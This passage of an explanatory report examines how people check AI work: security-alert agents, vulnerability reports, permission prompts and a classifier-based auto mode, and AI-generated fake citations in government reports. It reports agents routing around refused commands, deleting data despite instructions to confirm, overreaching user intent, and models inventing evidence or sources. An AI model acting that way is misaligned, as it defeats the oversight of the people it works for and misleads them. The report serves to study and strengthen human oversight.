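| Analysts read them and see the verdicts | 13 | 11 | 120 |
| Analysts read them without the verdicts | 20 | 4 | 300 |

Bono is right by raw accuracy. Analysts who read the emails with the verdicts visible add about nine errors for each one they remove, and those who read them with the verdicts hidden add 15 for each one. Closing the emails unread scores higher even under the trial's own system, which gave analysts four points for a malicious email and one for a harmless one.

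A missed attack may cost far more than four times as much as a false alarm, though. Let *M* be the average cost of a missed threat, *A* the cost of a false alarm and *R* the cost of reading one email. The three treatments then cost:

- closed unread: 24*M*
- read with verdicts: 11*M* + 120*A* + 881*R*
- read without verdicts: 4*M* + 300*A* + 881*R*

Suppose an analyst spends two minutes on each email at $60 an hour, so *R* is $2. If a false alarm just means a colleague takes a second look, *A* might be $10. Closing the emails unread is then cheapest when a missed threat costs less than about $230, and reading them without the verdicts is cheapest above about $260. Showing the verdicts is cheapest only between those two figures.

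If a false alarm blocks a customer's message or forces someone to reset their passwords, *A* might be $50. Closing the emails is then cheapest up to about $600, showing the verdicts is cheapest between about $600 and about $1,290, and hiding the verdicts is cheapest above that.

*M* is an average over all missed threats, most of which do no damage. If one in 100 leads to a loss of $50,000, *M* is $500. At that value, the company should hide the verdicts if a false alarm costs $10 and close the emails unread if it costs $50. The trial can't show which option is best for a given company, because that depends on what happens after an analyst marks an email "malicious". A company can often make that step cheaper, for example by holding the email for a second opinion before blocking the sender.

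The agent's recall matters just as much. If it missed only 6 of the 119 threats, analysts who saw its verdicts would recover about 3 of them and still raise roughly 120 false alarms. Even ignoring the time spent reading, the review would then be justified only if a missed threat were about 37 times as harmful as a false alarm, compared with 9 times in the original example.

Hiding the verdicts is also hard, because an analyst who knows that the agent cleared all 881 emails in a batch effectively knows the verdict on each one. The control group saw malicious and harmless emails mixed together. To get anything like its results, the company would have to mix the cleared emails with flagged ones and remove the labels, which would make the queue longer.

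The example probably overstates how well the analysts would do, for two reasons. First, threats are rarer here, at fewer than one in 36 cleared emails compared with one in 20 in the trial, and people tend to miss more of what they rarely see. Second, the errors Bono planted were emails that the agent had actually classified correctly. The agent's own mistakes are likely to be on more deceptive emails, which people would also find harder. A company that can't read all 881 emails could still read those that would do the most harm if misclassified, such as requests to change bank details.

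### Models that sort alerts alone

The agent's 80% is an assumption, and a company needs the real figure for its own alerts. Three tests published in 2026 measured how well models sort security alerts on their own, and their results differ widely.

| Test and system | Real alerts in the test | Real alerts wrongly closed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 network alerts, GPT-5 | 50% | 2 of 50 (4%) |
| Simulated company, Gemini 4 | 57% | 21 of 59 (36%) |
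| Replayed four-day attack, best of five common methods | 18% | 91 of 225 (40.4%) |
| The same attack, a four-part system called AIDA | 18% | 7 of 225 (3.1%) |

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell if a network alert was real. Each model received the alert and a recording of the network traffic that had triggered it. On 100 alerts, half of them real, GPT-5 was right 98% of the time, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 96%, and the much smaller GPT-4o mini 75%. Newer models would probably do better.

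A 98% score on a balanced test set is hard to translate to a security operations center, where real attacks are rare. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement at one large organisation in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts, or 10 in every 100,000, were linked to a real attack. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrongly flagged 4 of the 50 false alerts in the test, a rate that would produce about 8,000 false alarms per 100,000 alerts. GPT-5 flagged none of the 50, but a sample that small is compatible with a true rate of up to 5.8%.

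The test also provides little evidence about missed attacks. In a second set of 35 alerts, only five were real attacks, and each of the four models that Jajodia and colleagues tested caught four of them. GPT-5's overall accuracy on that set was 97.1%, even though it missed one of the five attacks.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) simulated a large technology company's logs and placed a model at the end of the detection system, where it could close an alert or pass it to an analyst. The models cut false alarms from 33 a day to about 3. But Gemini 4 also closed 21 of the 59 alerts that showed part of an attack, and a cheaper model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, closed 31.

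One attack can set off several alerts, so closing one of them doesn't always lose the attack. Canale therefore also counted the attacks left with no open alerts. Of the 39 attacks that the detection system had found, Gemini 4 closed every alert for 12, and Flash-Lite did so for 17. Both models shortened the queue, so a security manager who looked only at its length would have missed these losses.

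A fixed rule reduced the number of lost attacks from 17 to 11. Canale allowed Flash-Lite to close an alert only if the model was at least 90% confident and the detection system's own risk score was below 0.9. False alarms rose from about 3 a day to about 7, still far fewer than the original 33.

None of the models' answers in that simulation cited an event that was missing from the material they had received. A reviewer who checked only whether the cited events were real would therefore have approved every wrong closure. To catch the errors, the reviewer would also have had to check whether the events supported the verdict and what else might have happened around the same time.

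### Why agents close real attacks

The third test shows how much depends on the search for evidence. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed the logs of a simulated four-day attack through a working monitoring system. Their agents received only the alert and had to search the logs themselves, as an analyst would. All the agents in the main comparison used GPT-4.1, an older model, so the differences between them come from the procedure.

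Agents using five widely used procedures wrongly closed 40.4% to 70.2% of the attack alerts. Many of these errors followed searches that found nothing. With a common method that alternates between reasoning and searching, the agent closed 98.6% of attack alerts when no search returned a record and 30.3% when at least one did. The agents treated an empty result as a sign that the alert was harmless, although it may only mean that they searched for the wrong address or hour.

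Asking the agent to review its own work introduced more errors than it fixed. Under one procedure, the agent corrected 16 wrong decisions but reversed 79 correct ones. Under another, it corrected 25 and reversed 132. Under the first procedure, the agent made most of its changes without any new log records, only reinterpreting what it had already read.

Tsegai and colleagues built AIDA in response, and it cut the share of missed attack alerts to 3.1%. A "strategist" decides what to look for and proposes a verdict, an ordinary program runs the searches, an "adversary" challenges the proposal without seeing the strategist's reasoning, and a "judge" decides. AIDA treats a question as still open when a search finds nothing, and it requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to pass it on.

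The results don't show that the separate review caused the drop in missed attacks. The judge overturned the strategist's proposal on 31 of the 1,247 alerts. All 31 changes removed false alarms, so none of them prevented a missed attack. In a smaller test on 300 alerts, the strategist alone caught 50 of 54 attack alerts, the same number as the full system. Adding the reviewers cut false alarms from five to one, but that improvement was too small to rule out chance.

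The better search is the more likely reason. AIDA made about twice as many searches before closing an alert as before passing one on, and it never decided on an attack alert without first finding some records. Separate review removed the strategist's errors of commission, but the reviewers saw the same evidence as the strategist and so missed the same things. In a second simulated attack, the strategist once searched for a web address that appeared only once in the logs, found only the original alert, and closed it with both reviewers' agreement.

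A human reviewer who reads only the agent's summary is in the same position as AIDA's judge. The reviewer would benefit from seeing which searches the agent ran and how many records each returned. A company could also send a person every alert that an agent would close without having found anything. Across the five common procedures, this rule would have caught 211 of the 602 missed attack alerts, and nearly one in five of the alerts it sent to a person would have been real.

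AIDA passed 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, and about 95% of those were real. That share, too, would be much lower in practice. AIDA wrongly flagged roughly 12 of 1,022 harmless alerts, and at the base rate of 0.01%, the same error rate would give analysts more than 100 false alarms for each real attack.

### What analysts do with a model's work

Analysts seem to use general-purpose language models mostly to help them understand things. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study by Singh and colleagues of 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at one security operations centre sent to a language model over ten months. In 31% of the queries, the analyst wanted to understand a command, such as a line of code found on an infected computer. Few asked the model to make an important security decision.

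That sort of use leaves the decision with the analyst, but the model's errors can still affect it. If the model's output describes a command as only listing files when it also deletes the logs, the analyst may close the case because of that mistake. The queries don't show whether analysts checked the answers.

Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 SOC workers, including analysts, engineers and managers from 17 organisations, and asked them to rate five risks of using language models. Over-reliance ranked highest in almost all the interviews, above hallucination, where a model makes something up. The chief security officer of a large company said their worries had shifted from "chasing ghosts" to "missed attacks".

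The participants mostly blamed people and working conditions for over-reliance on the model, citing time pressure, fatigue and getting used to a tool that is usually right. One SOC manager expected that staff would skip a review because it was easier, then skip it again, until the model was making decisions even though nobody had approved the change. A few participants admitted that they didn't always check the model's output.

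The ranking reflects the opinions of volunteers interested in the subject, and the researchers chose the five risks themselves. It does fit the experiments, however. In Bono's trial, the damage came from analysts accepting a plausible verdict, and in Canale's simulation, the models closed real attacks without inventing anything.

Most interviewees wanted models to lean towards false positives, so that a person makes the final check. Bono's results give this some support, because analysts did examine "malicious" verdicts independently, so leaning this way puts more of the model's errors among the verdicts that people check. But if the model flags too much, analysts will learn to ignore it. One manager's model repeatedly reported the nightly backups as data theft, since large encrypted transfers at night look suspicious to anyone who doesn't know the schedule.

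#### A field study of live tickets

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of review in real work. Two of the researchers joined a university's SOC as analysts and built an agent that gathers evidence about an alert and drafts the closing report. Six other analysts then used it on 108 live tickets. The agent could only read data, and an analyst made every final decision.

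The analysts reused at least part of the draft in 91% of tickets but agreed with its verdict in only 67%, often keeping the evidence and changing the conclusion. Of 40 alerts that the agent marked as uncertain, they closed 26 as harmless. Fifteen of those closures drew on the local knowledge that organisations hope a reviewer will bring. They involved the same type of connection, which looks odd on most networks but is ordinary at a university where students run their own devices.

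The agent classified seven cases as malicious that the analyst classified as harmless. The researchers judged only one of these to be a clear mistake by the agent, and judged that the other six could have been classified either way. In another ticket, the agent named a suspicious web address that appeared nowhere in the alert or the search results. The analyst discovered this by asking where the address had come from.

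Banstola and colleagues take such cases as a sign that analysts stayed vigilant. But the analysts also accepted all 38 of the agent's "harmless" verdicts. Those verdicts may all have been correct, since most alerts in a SOC are harmless. However, analysts who never questioned a "harmless" verdict would also have accepted all 38, and nobody independently checked the closed tickets for missed attacks.

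The agent became popular only after it began to attach screenshots of the pages it had consulted. Analysts used it on three tickets in the first four weeks and on 105 in the following two months. They hadn't trusted written claims that a security service had flagged an address, because they had to look the address up again to know whether the claim was invented. The program took the screenshots directly from the source, and the text-only model couldn't fabricate them. The three heaviest users estimated that the agent saved them roughly 30% to 50% of their time.

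Screenshots let reviewers quickly confirm what the agent found. They can't show a search the agent never ran, so they do little to help catch the kind of error that Tsegai and colleagues found most often.

### Vulnerability reports and the case of curl

Unlike an alert, a vulnerability report can come from anyone, since many software projects accept public submissions. A language model lets a person with no expertise write a convincing report in minutes, and the project's maintainers then have to find out whether it is true.

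Daniel Stenberg, who founded and leads curl, a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet, has described on his blog how the project's problem with vulnerability reports changed. In 2025, fewer than 5% of the reports curl received turned out to be real. In 2026 the share recovered to about 15%, but the number of reports kept growing. The main limit became the time people had to review the reports, rather than the reports' quality.

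Better reports can mean more work. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a review takes three hours and a confirmed flaw takes another ten to fix, test and announce. A valid report then takes 13 hours of work, compared with three for an invalid one.

| | Share confirmed | Reports | Real flaws | Hours reviewing | Hours fixing | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 5% | 100 | 5 | 300 | 50 | 350 |
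| After | 15% | 200 | 30 | 600 | 300 | 900 |

The reviewers now spend 20 hours for each real flaw they confirm, down from 60, but they need more than two and a half times as many hours in total. If they still have only 350 hours, real flaws will wait in the queue, and a delay in reviewing these is more dangerous than a delay in reviewing false reports.

When most reports are worthless, a filter that discards the obvious nonsense saves reviewers a lot of work. As report quality rises, the filter saves less, and the project needs more reviewers, faster checks or a good way to decide what to read first. Requiring every sender to include a working demonstration moves some of the effort back to them, but it won't limit the volume for long because models can write demonstrations too.

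Projects that choose their own scanning tool also have to validate its findings. One scan of curl's code produced 45 findings, of which 5 were confirmed. At three hours each, checking them all would take 135 hours, or 27 for each confirmed flaw. That may be an excellent use of time if attackers could run the same scan. But saying that the tool "found 45 vulnerabilities" would overstate the result ninefold, so reports of flaws found by AI should include how many people confirmed.

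### Reproducing a flaw and rating its severity

A reviewer can check a reported flaw by reproducing it. If a report claims that a certain file causes a program to overwrite its own memory, the reviewer runs the program on that file to see whether this happens. This is one of the strongest checks available for any model output, because the result doesn't depend on how well the report is written or what the reviewer thinks of the model. Other people can also repeat the test and should get the same result.

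The reviewer has to run the test personally or have a trusted program run it. Jajodia and colleagues found that some models, when they couldn't complete an investigation, made up answers or described simulations that never took place. Text in a report that looks like the output of a crashed program therefore doesn't prove that the program crashed.

A good reproduction also has to test the right thing:

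1. **Use the official software.** The reviewer should build or download the released version, since a demonstration may come with an altered copy that contains the flaw.
2. **Isolate it.** A file designed to attack a program may well succeed, so the test belongs on a machine that holds nothing of value.
3. **Enter where an attacker could.** A report may show that an internal function crashes when it receives an impossible value. If the rest of the program never passes it such a value, the crash is real but nobody can exploit it.
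4. **Run a comparison.** The reviewer should try a harmless file as well. If the program crashes on both, the cause may be the test setup.
5. **Repeat the test after the fix.** If the program still fails, the fix doesn't work. If it passes, the fix handles that input, though perhaps not a slightly different one.

A reviewer learns much more from a successful reproduction than from a failed one. Some flaws appear only on one operating system, or only when two events happen within a few milliseconds of each other. If a reviewer tries for an hour and sees nothing, the report is less likely to be true, but it could still be correct. A reviewer with hundreds of reports waiting can reasonably ask the sender for more details and move on, but should record the result as "not reproduced" rather than "no flaw". Reproducing a reported flaw also cannot reveal other flaws that the report leaves out.

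Severity is much harder to check, because testing the program can't settle it. Two reviewers can test the faulty login page from the earlier example, see the same customer data appear on the screen and still disagree about how severe the flaw is, given that only staff can reach the page.

The answer depends on facts outside the code, such as who can reach the page, what the database holds and whether another system would stop the attack. A company can look these up for its own login page. The maintainers of a library like curl usually can't, because other people build it into products the maintainers have never seen. The same flaw might be trivial in one product and disastrous in another.

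Reviewers can narrow disagreement over a severity rating by splitting it into smaller questions. A test can show whether an attacker needs a password, whether a victim has to click on something, and whether the attacker can change data or only read it. Reviewers still have to judge how much those facts matter to a particular organisation. If a model supplied the rating, they can check its answers to the smaller questions one by one, which is more useful than asking whether "severe" sounds right.

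When a team doesn't have time to review every report, it usually starts with those that claim the highest severity. Reports from a model that labels every finding "critical" therefore get read ahead of others, while a serious flaw that a model underrates may go unread for weeks. Before anyone tries to reproduce a flaw in full, a quick check of whether an outsider could reach the affected code gives the team a better basis for ordering the queue than the severity label.

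## Approving the actions of AI agents

An agent's incorrect command can destroy data as soon as it runs, whereas an incorrect vulnerability report wastes someone's time. Many agents therefore ask the user for permission before certain actions. This gives the user a last chance to prevent harm, but people who face many such requests tend to approve nearly all of them.

### What a permission prompt asks

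Suppose a company asks a coding agent to delete customers who have been inactive for two years from its database. The agent writes a command, and the program that runs the agent checks it against a set of rules. Reading a file usually goes ahead without a question. A deletion does not, so the program pauses and shows the user the command:

`DELETE FROM customers WHERE last_login < '2024-12-05'`

The user can allow it once, allow all similar commands from now on, or deny it. Nothing happens until they answer.

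Anyone who knows a little about databases can read this line, but that isn't enough to decide well whether to approve it. The line doesn't show whether the agent is connected to the live database or a test copy, or whether a backup exists. The user also has to judge whether the last login is a sensible measure of inactivity, and whether the command does only what they asked for.

Most approval prompts give users little help in judging an agent's actions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of agents and their safeguards, found that the typical prompt in commercial products is a raw command on a single line, the least informative kind. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that uninformative prompts played a part in 31 of them. One prompt requested approval to run `python3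 setup.py`, which looks like a routine installation but runs whatever code the file contains. In 80 reports, including a few of those 31, users had turned on automatic approval, so the agent could act without asking.

Sometimes an action is dangerous because of the steps before it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent copies the raw invoices into a file called report.csv, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks harmless in an approval prompt that shows only this step.

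Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers. Each person judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
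| The same facts, organised around the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

From the first row to the last, the catch rate rises from 45% to about 76%, and the false override rate from about 8% to 14%. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Better prompts also take about twice as long to answer, so someone who receives 100 a day would spend 55 minutes on them instead of 27.

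### The study of 1,053 testers

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, used to ask for permission by default. In August 2026, Anthropic began to replace these prompts with "auto mode", in which a classifier (a language model that labels actions as safe or dangerous) decides whether to allow them. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode has since become the starting mode on every plan.

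Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) justifies the change with an experiment on 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about permission prompts. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed. Anthropic also measured how the classifier handled the same commands.

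| | Classifier stopped it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester allowed it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier stopped 89%. Together they would have stopped 943 (89.6%), only 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier alone.

The testers were also less likely to stop the commands that the classifier missed, which is where a second check would have been most useful. They stopped only 5.2% of these (6 of 116), compared with 14.6% of the commands it caught. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, and it suggests that some commands were hard for both to recognize as harmful.

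#### Approval fatigue

Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session stopped it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the decline, but it may not be the only one. Anthropic doesn't report how the vendor chose when to show the command, and testers who click through prompts quickly may be more likely to reach their fiftieth. Testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even near the start, so fatigue can't explain most of the failures, and shorter sessions alone would not have made them good reviewers.

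The decline means that asking more often can make an agent less safe, as *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues. Suppose an agent takes 500 actions in a session, 10 of them dangerous, and the reviewer catches 17% of the dangerous actions in the first 50 prompts and 5% after that. If the agent asks about all 500, the reviewer will stop an average of 0.6 dangerous actions. If it asks only about the 20 riskiest, and 6 of those are dangerous, the reviewer will stop about one, which is better but still poor.

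### Why people may add more elsewhere

The 0.6-point gain comes from one arrangement, in which a person who knows little about the project checks commands that a strong classifier also checks. A company with no classifier would lose all 143 of the testers' catches if it removed the person.

The commands in the study were also clearly dangerous, which makes them easier for a classifier to catch. Real mistakes are often harder to recognise, because the same command can be fine or disastrous depending on what the user wanted. In an earlier test described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user intended. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user had asked the agent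 to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

The person who gave that instruction knows what they meant by it. The testers lacked this kind of knowledge because they were not working on their own projects. The classifier lacks it too, unless the user has typed it. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. In the database example, it would have no information about customers who order by telephone and never log in. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test built around ambiguous instructions, found that the classifier missed considerably more than the company had reported.

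People also catch more when bad requests are common and judging them is the main task. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, where half the requests were unsafe, participants caught 45% of the unsafe ones even with the worst prompt. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. Those who decided on each action individually blocked 59.6% of the seven. These experiments differ from Anthropic's in many other ways, and some of Yan's "overreach" was mild, such as telephoning the airport to confirm a flight. But a developer at work, who sees a dangerous command perhaps once in hundreds of prompts, is in a situation much closer to that of Anthropic's testers.

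#### What the experiment leaves open

Because the study had 1,053 testers, the 13.6% is a precise estimate of how they behaved in this setting. It is uncertain whether developers behave the same way on their own systems, where a mistake would have consequences for them. They may be more careful there, or less careful because nobody is evaluating them. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the study can't show whether a few people are reliably good at catching such commands and could review them for others.

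Anthropic also does not report how often the testers rejected safe commands, so their false override rate is unknown. In a separate test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4%.

Anthropic was also studying its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. It reports that, among its business customers, people who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. This commercial interest is not a reason to dismiss a gap as large as the one between 13.6% and 89%, but another organisation should repeat the experiment.

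### What happens in everyday use

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic, which takes this as a sign that many people click without reading. That may be true, but the high approval rate alone doesn't show it. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, even a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes before starting work, which shows that people who approve nearly every command will stop and think about a different kind of request. This figure isn't a catch rate either, because a plan is easier to disagree with than a command, and someone who rejects a plan may just want a detail changed.

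Many users have also stopped seeing some prompts. About 62% have at some point turned off permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of sessions start with the checks off. These groups overlap with the 43% of command-line users who have a standing rule that allows any command starting with, for example, "python". Such a rule is nearly the same as having no check, since a Python script can do almost anything.

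Developers describe their own behaviour more favourably. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. About three-quarters said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. This closer scrutiny would help if the prompt made such requests easy to recognise.

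#### The flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how much harm the agent had done in each session and whether the user had explicitly asked for the action. The agent did serious harm that the user had not requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions under manual approval and 2.4% of those under auto mode.

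This evidence is weaker than the experiment, in which people and the classifier judged the same commands, because here the users chose their own mode. Developers working on live systems may prefer manual approval because their work is risky, and they would then have more serious accidents even if manual approval and the classifier were equally good.

The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flag. In an invented example, each mode has 63 sessions with serious harm. If the systems flag 1,000 sessions under manual approval and 2,625 under auto mode, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the amount of harm is the same. The observed difference is consistent with the experiment, but it can't confirm that the classifier was the cause.

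### Criticism and the company's own advice

The programmer Simon Willison accepts that asking people to approve every few steps does not produce safe behaviour. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) points out that a classifier that catches 89% of dangerous commands still lets 11% through, and he asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. He would rather run agents without access to any data or tools that could cause serious harm. Large companies broadly agree that constant approval fails. The Next Web, a technology news site, reports that Eric Brandwine of Amazon's security division expects such oversight to break down quickly as reviewers lose focus.

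Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves, rather than rely on the classifier, when making high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems that a business depends on). In its earlier article, it said that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who actually checks every action carefully.

Some customers follow this advice. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, a promotional article for Anthropic, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who turns auto mode off and checks each action by hand when working on live infrastructure, and a manager at Garner Health who stops the classifier from approving messages to other people. Both answer a small number of prompts about things they know well. That should suit people better than the conditions in the experiment, although nobody has measured these reviewers' catch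 rates.

### Actions, plans, limits and finished work

A person can also check an agent's work before it starts or after it ends. In the database example, the agent could treat telephone customers as inactive because they never log in. It could send its command to the live database instead of the test copy. Or the database could automatically delete each customer's invoices along with the customer's record, although the company has to keep the invoices.

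| What the person does | Telephone customers count as inactive | The command goes to the live database | Invoices disappear too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves each action | Can catch it by questioning the date rule | Can catch it if the prompt names the database | Unlikely to catch it, because the command doesn't mention invoices |
| Approves a plan | Can catch it if the plan defines "inactive" | Can't catch it, because the plan mentions only the test copy | Can catch it only by knowing how the tables are linked |
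| Sets limits in advance | Can't catch it | Prevents it if the agent has no right to delete there | Prevents it only if a limit protects invoices |
| Reviews finished work | Can catch it by reading the list of deleted customers | Too late without a backup | Can catch it by counting invoices before and after |

Of these checks, only approving single actions shows a person the exact command before it runs. But refusing a command may not prevent the outcome the user objects to. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that, after several refusals, an agent stopped asking and continued another way, which left the developer unsure whether it was still respecting the limits. If a user denies the deletion above, the agent might write a script that removes the same customers. Salerno and colleagues therefore want prompts to distinguish between refusing one command and ruling out the whole approach.

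Plans are fewer and easier to read than commands, and they let people object before the agent has done any work. But people may treat the plan as a record of what happened. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, most of them at Microsoft. Many judged the agent's finished work by its plan, assuming that the agent had followed it. Someone who does this in the database example will approve the work without learning that the command ran on the wrong database.

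A limit set in advance, such as an account that can't delete anything from the live database, works equally well on the first action and the five-hundredth. The system has to enforce the limit, because an agent can ignore an instruction. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, and it began deleting messages from the researcher's inbox anyway. Limits also don't prevent mistakes within what they allow. Someone interviewed by Salerno and colleagues gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and it changed others too.

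People can be reluctant to set firm limits. In Yan's experiment, one group wrote standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions still reached them as prompts, and they approved two-thirds of the overreach they saw. Overall, this group blocked about 40% of the overreach, roughly 20 percentage points less than people who were asked to approve every action. The "never" rules blocked everything they covered, but people wrote only 16 of them. Yan added participants to this group after the random assignment, so the size of the difference is a little uncertain. The participants were also not software professionals, and an administrator who sets limits for a whole company might be firmer.

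A person who reviews finished work before it takes effect can judge the result instead of predicting it. Software teams often work this way, holding a proposed change until someone accepts it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a 2026 incident in which a human reviewer refused a harmful code contribution from an agent the institute was testing.

This kind of review can also become superficial. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers often relied on passing tests instead of reading the code, partly because they had to review everything again each time the agent made a correction. In the database example, a test that only checks whether inactive customers are gone would pass even if the invoices were gone too. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies in which people checked records of an agent's steps. With the standard display,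 they missed small errors that had large effects. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but their final answers were not meaningfully more accurate.

For the database change, the company could use all four checks without asking for dozens of approvals. A person who knows the customers approves the definition of "inactive" in the plan. The agent then works on a test copy, through an account that can't reach the live database. Someone reads a sample of the deleted names and compares the number of invoices before and after. Once there is a backup, a person approves the one command that will run on the live database. None of these studies tested this combination, but it requires three decisions from people, each with something specific to check.

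## Checking compliance assessments, risk ratings and policy documents

Someone reviewing a compliance assessment usually has more time than someone approving an agent's commands, and can open every document the assessment cites. But much of the assessment is judgement, so the reviewer can't test it as directly as they could test a reported software flaw.

Suppose a regulation requires "regular" reviews of who can use which systems, and a company uses a model to assess its compliance from its policies and records. The reviewer can check the assessment in this order, starting with the checks that take the least effort.

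| What the model wrote | Question | Who should answer it |
|---|---|---|
| "Article 12; Access Policy, section 4.2" | Does each source exist? | Software |
| "Managers review staff access every quarter" | Does the source say this? | Software for quotations, a second model for paraphrases, a person for the key passages |
| "Evidence: review record signed on 30 September" | Does the evidence show that the control is in place? | An expert, with software to compare lists |
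| "Rating: 4 out of 5" | Is the rating right? | An expert, or two |
| "Gaps: none" | Is anything missing? | All three, working from the original documents |

### Does each source exist?

Software can look up every article, file and section number, and search a library catalogue for every book and journal article. This catches invented references better than a person reading through the list, because invented references tend to look plausible and a lookup doesn't depend on how they look. A person then follows up only the sources the software can't find, some of which will be real, since catalogues have gaps.

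#### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In a letter to Australia's Department of Finance, the consulting firm Deloitte (2025) explained how incorrect references got into a report it had delivered that July. The report reviewed the Targeted Compliance Framework, the rules and software that the government uses to enforce welfare recipients' obligations. At the very end of the work, the team had used generative AI to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete the citations and format them to fit a style guide, both of which it regarded as part of publishing.

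A newspaper then asked about four academic sources that appeared to be wrong. Two were books supposedly by the same scholar, from the same publisher, in the same year. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, which had commissioned the report, also heard about the problem from a journalist whom a welfare academic had contacted. The department asked Deloitte for an answer by the end of the day.

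According to the letter, the team had been trained to check AI output against source materials, and its review corrected some errors but missed others. In October, Deloitte (2025) apologised and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

The check that failed, looking up the sources, would have been easy to automate. The team had given the AI tool its complete source list, so a simple program could have compared the finished citations with that list. The timing also mattered, because any reference that a model has worked on needs checking again afterwards, even if the task was only formatting.

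The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2026) is the third version of the report and corrects errors in the second. The department doesn't say whether AI caused those errors. CFO Dive, a news site for finance executives, reports that Deloitte refunded more than A$97,000 of a contract worth about A$440,000.

#### South Africa's draft AI policy

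On 10 April 2026, South Africa's government published a draft national policy on AI for public comment. The technology news site ITWeb (2026) credits the news outlet News24 with discovering that several academic journals cited in the draft did not exist. The law firm DLA Piper's *Withdrawal of South Africa draft AI policy* (2026) reports that at least 10% of the academic references were invented, and Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026) reports that these appeared to be AI-generated. The communications minister withdrew the draft 16 days after publication.

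*Malatsi withdraws draft AI policy over fictitious sources* (Nozulela, 2026) reports that the Cabinet had already approved the draft. But ministers who approve a policy are deciding whether they want it, and few would look up its references. Checking them was the department's job, and the minister called the outcome a serious failure of quality control.

Checking even some of the references would probably have exposed the problem. If one reference in ten is false, a random sample of 10 has a 65% chance of including at least one false reference, and a sample of 30 has a 96% chance. Finding a single invented source is reason enough to check all the others.

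### Does the source say what the assessment claims?

A source may exist but not support the sentence that cites it. In the example, the wording of section 4.2 might be that managers "should aim to" review access every quarter, or the section might cover only administrators' accounts. Software can search the policy for exact quotations, and a second model can compare paraphrases with the original passages and flag any mismatch. A person should read the flagged passages, as well as the few on which the conclusion depends, even if the second model didn't flag them. In this example, the conclusion depends on one sentence of the policy, which takes a minute to check.

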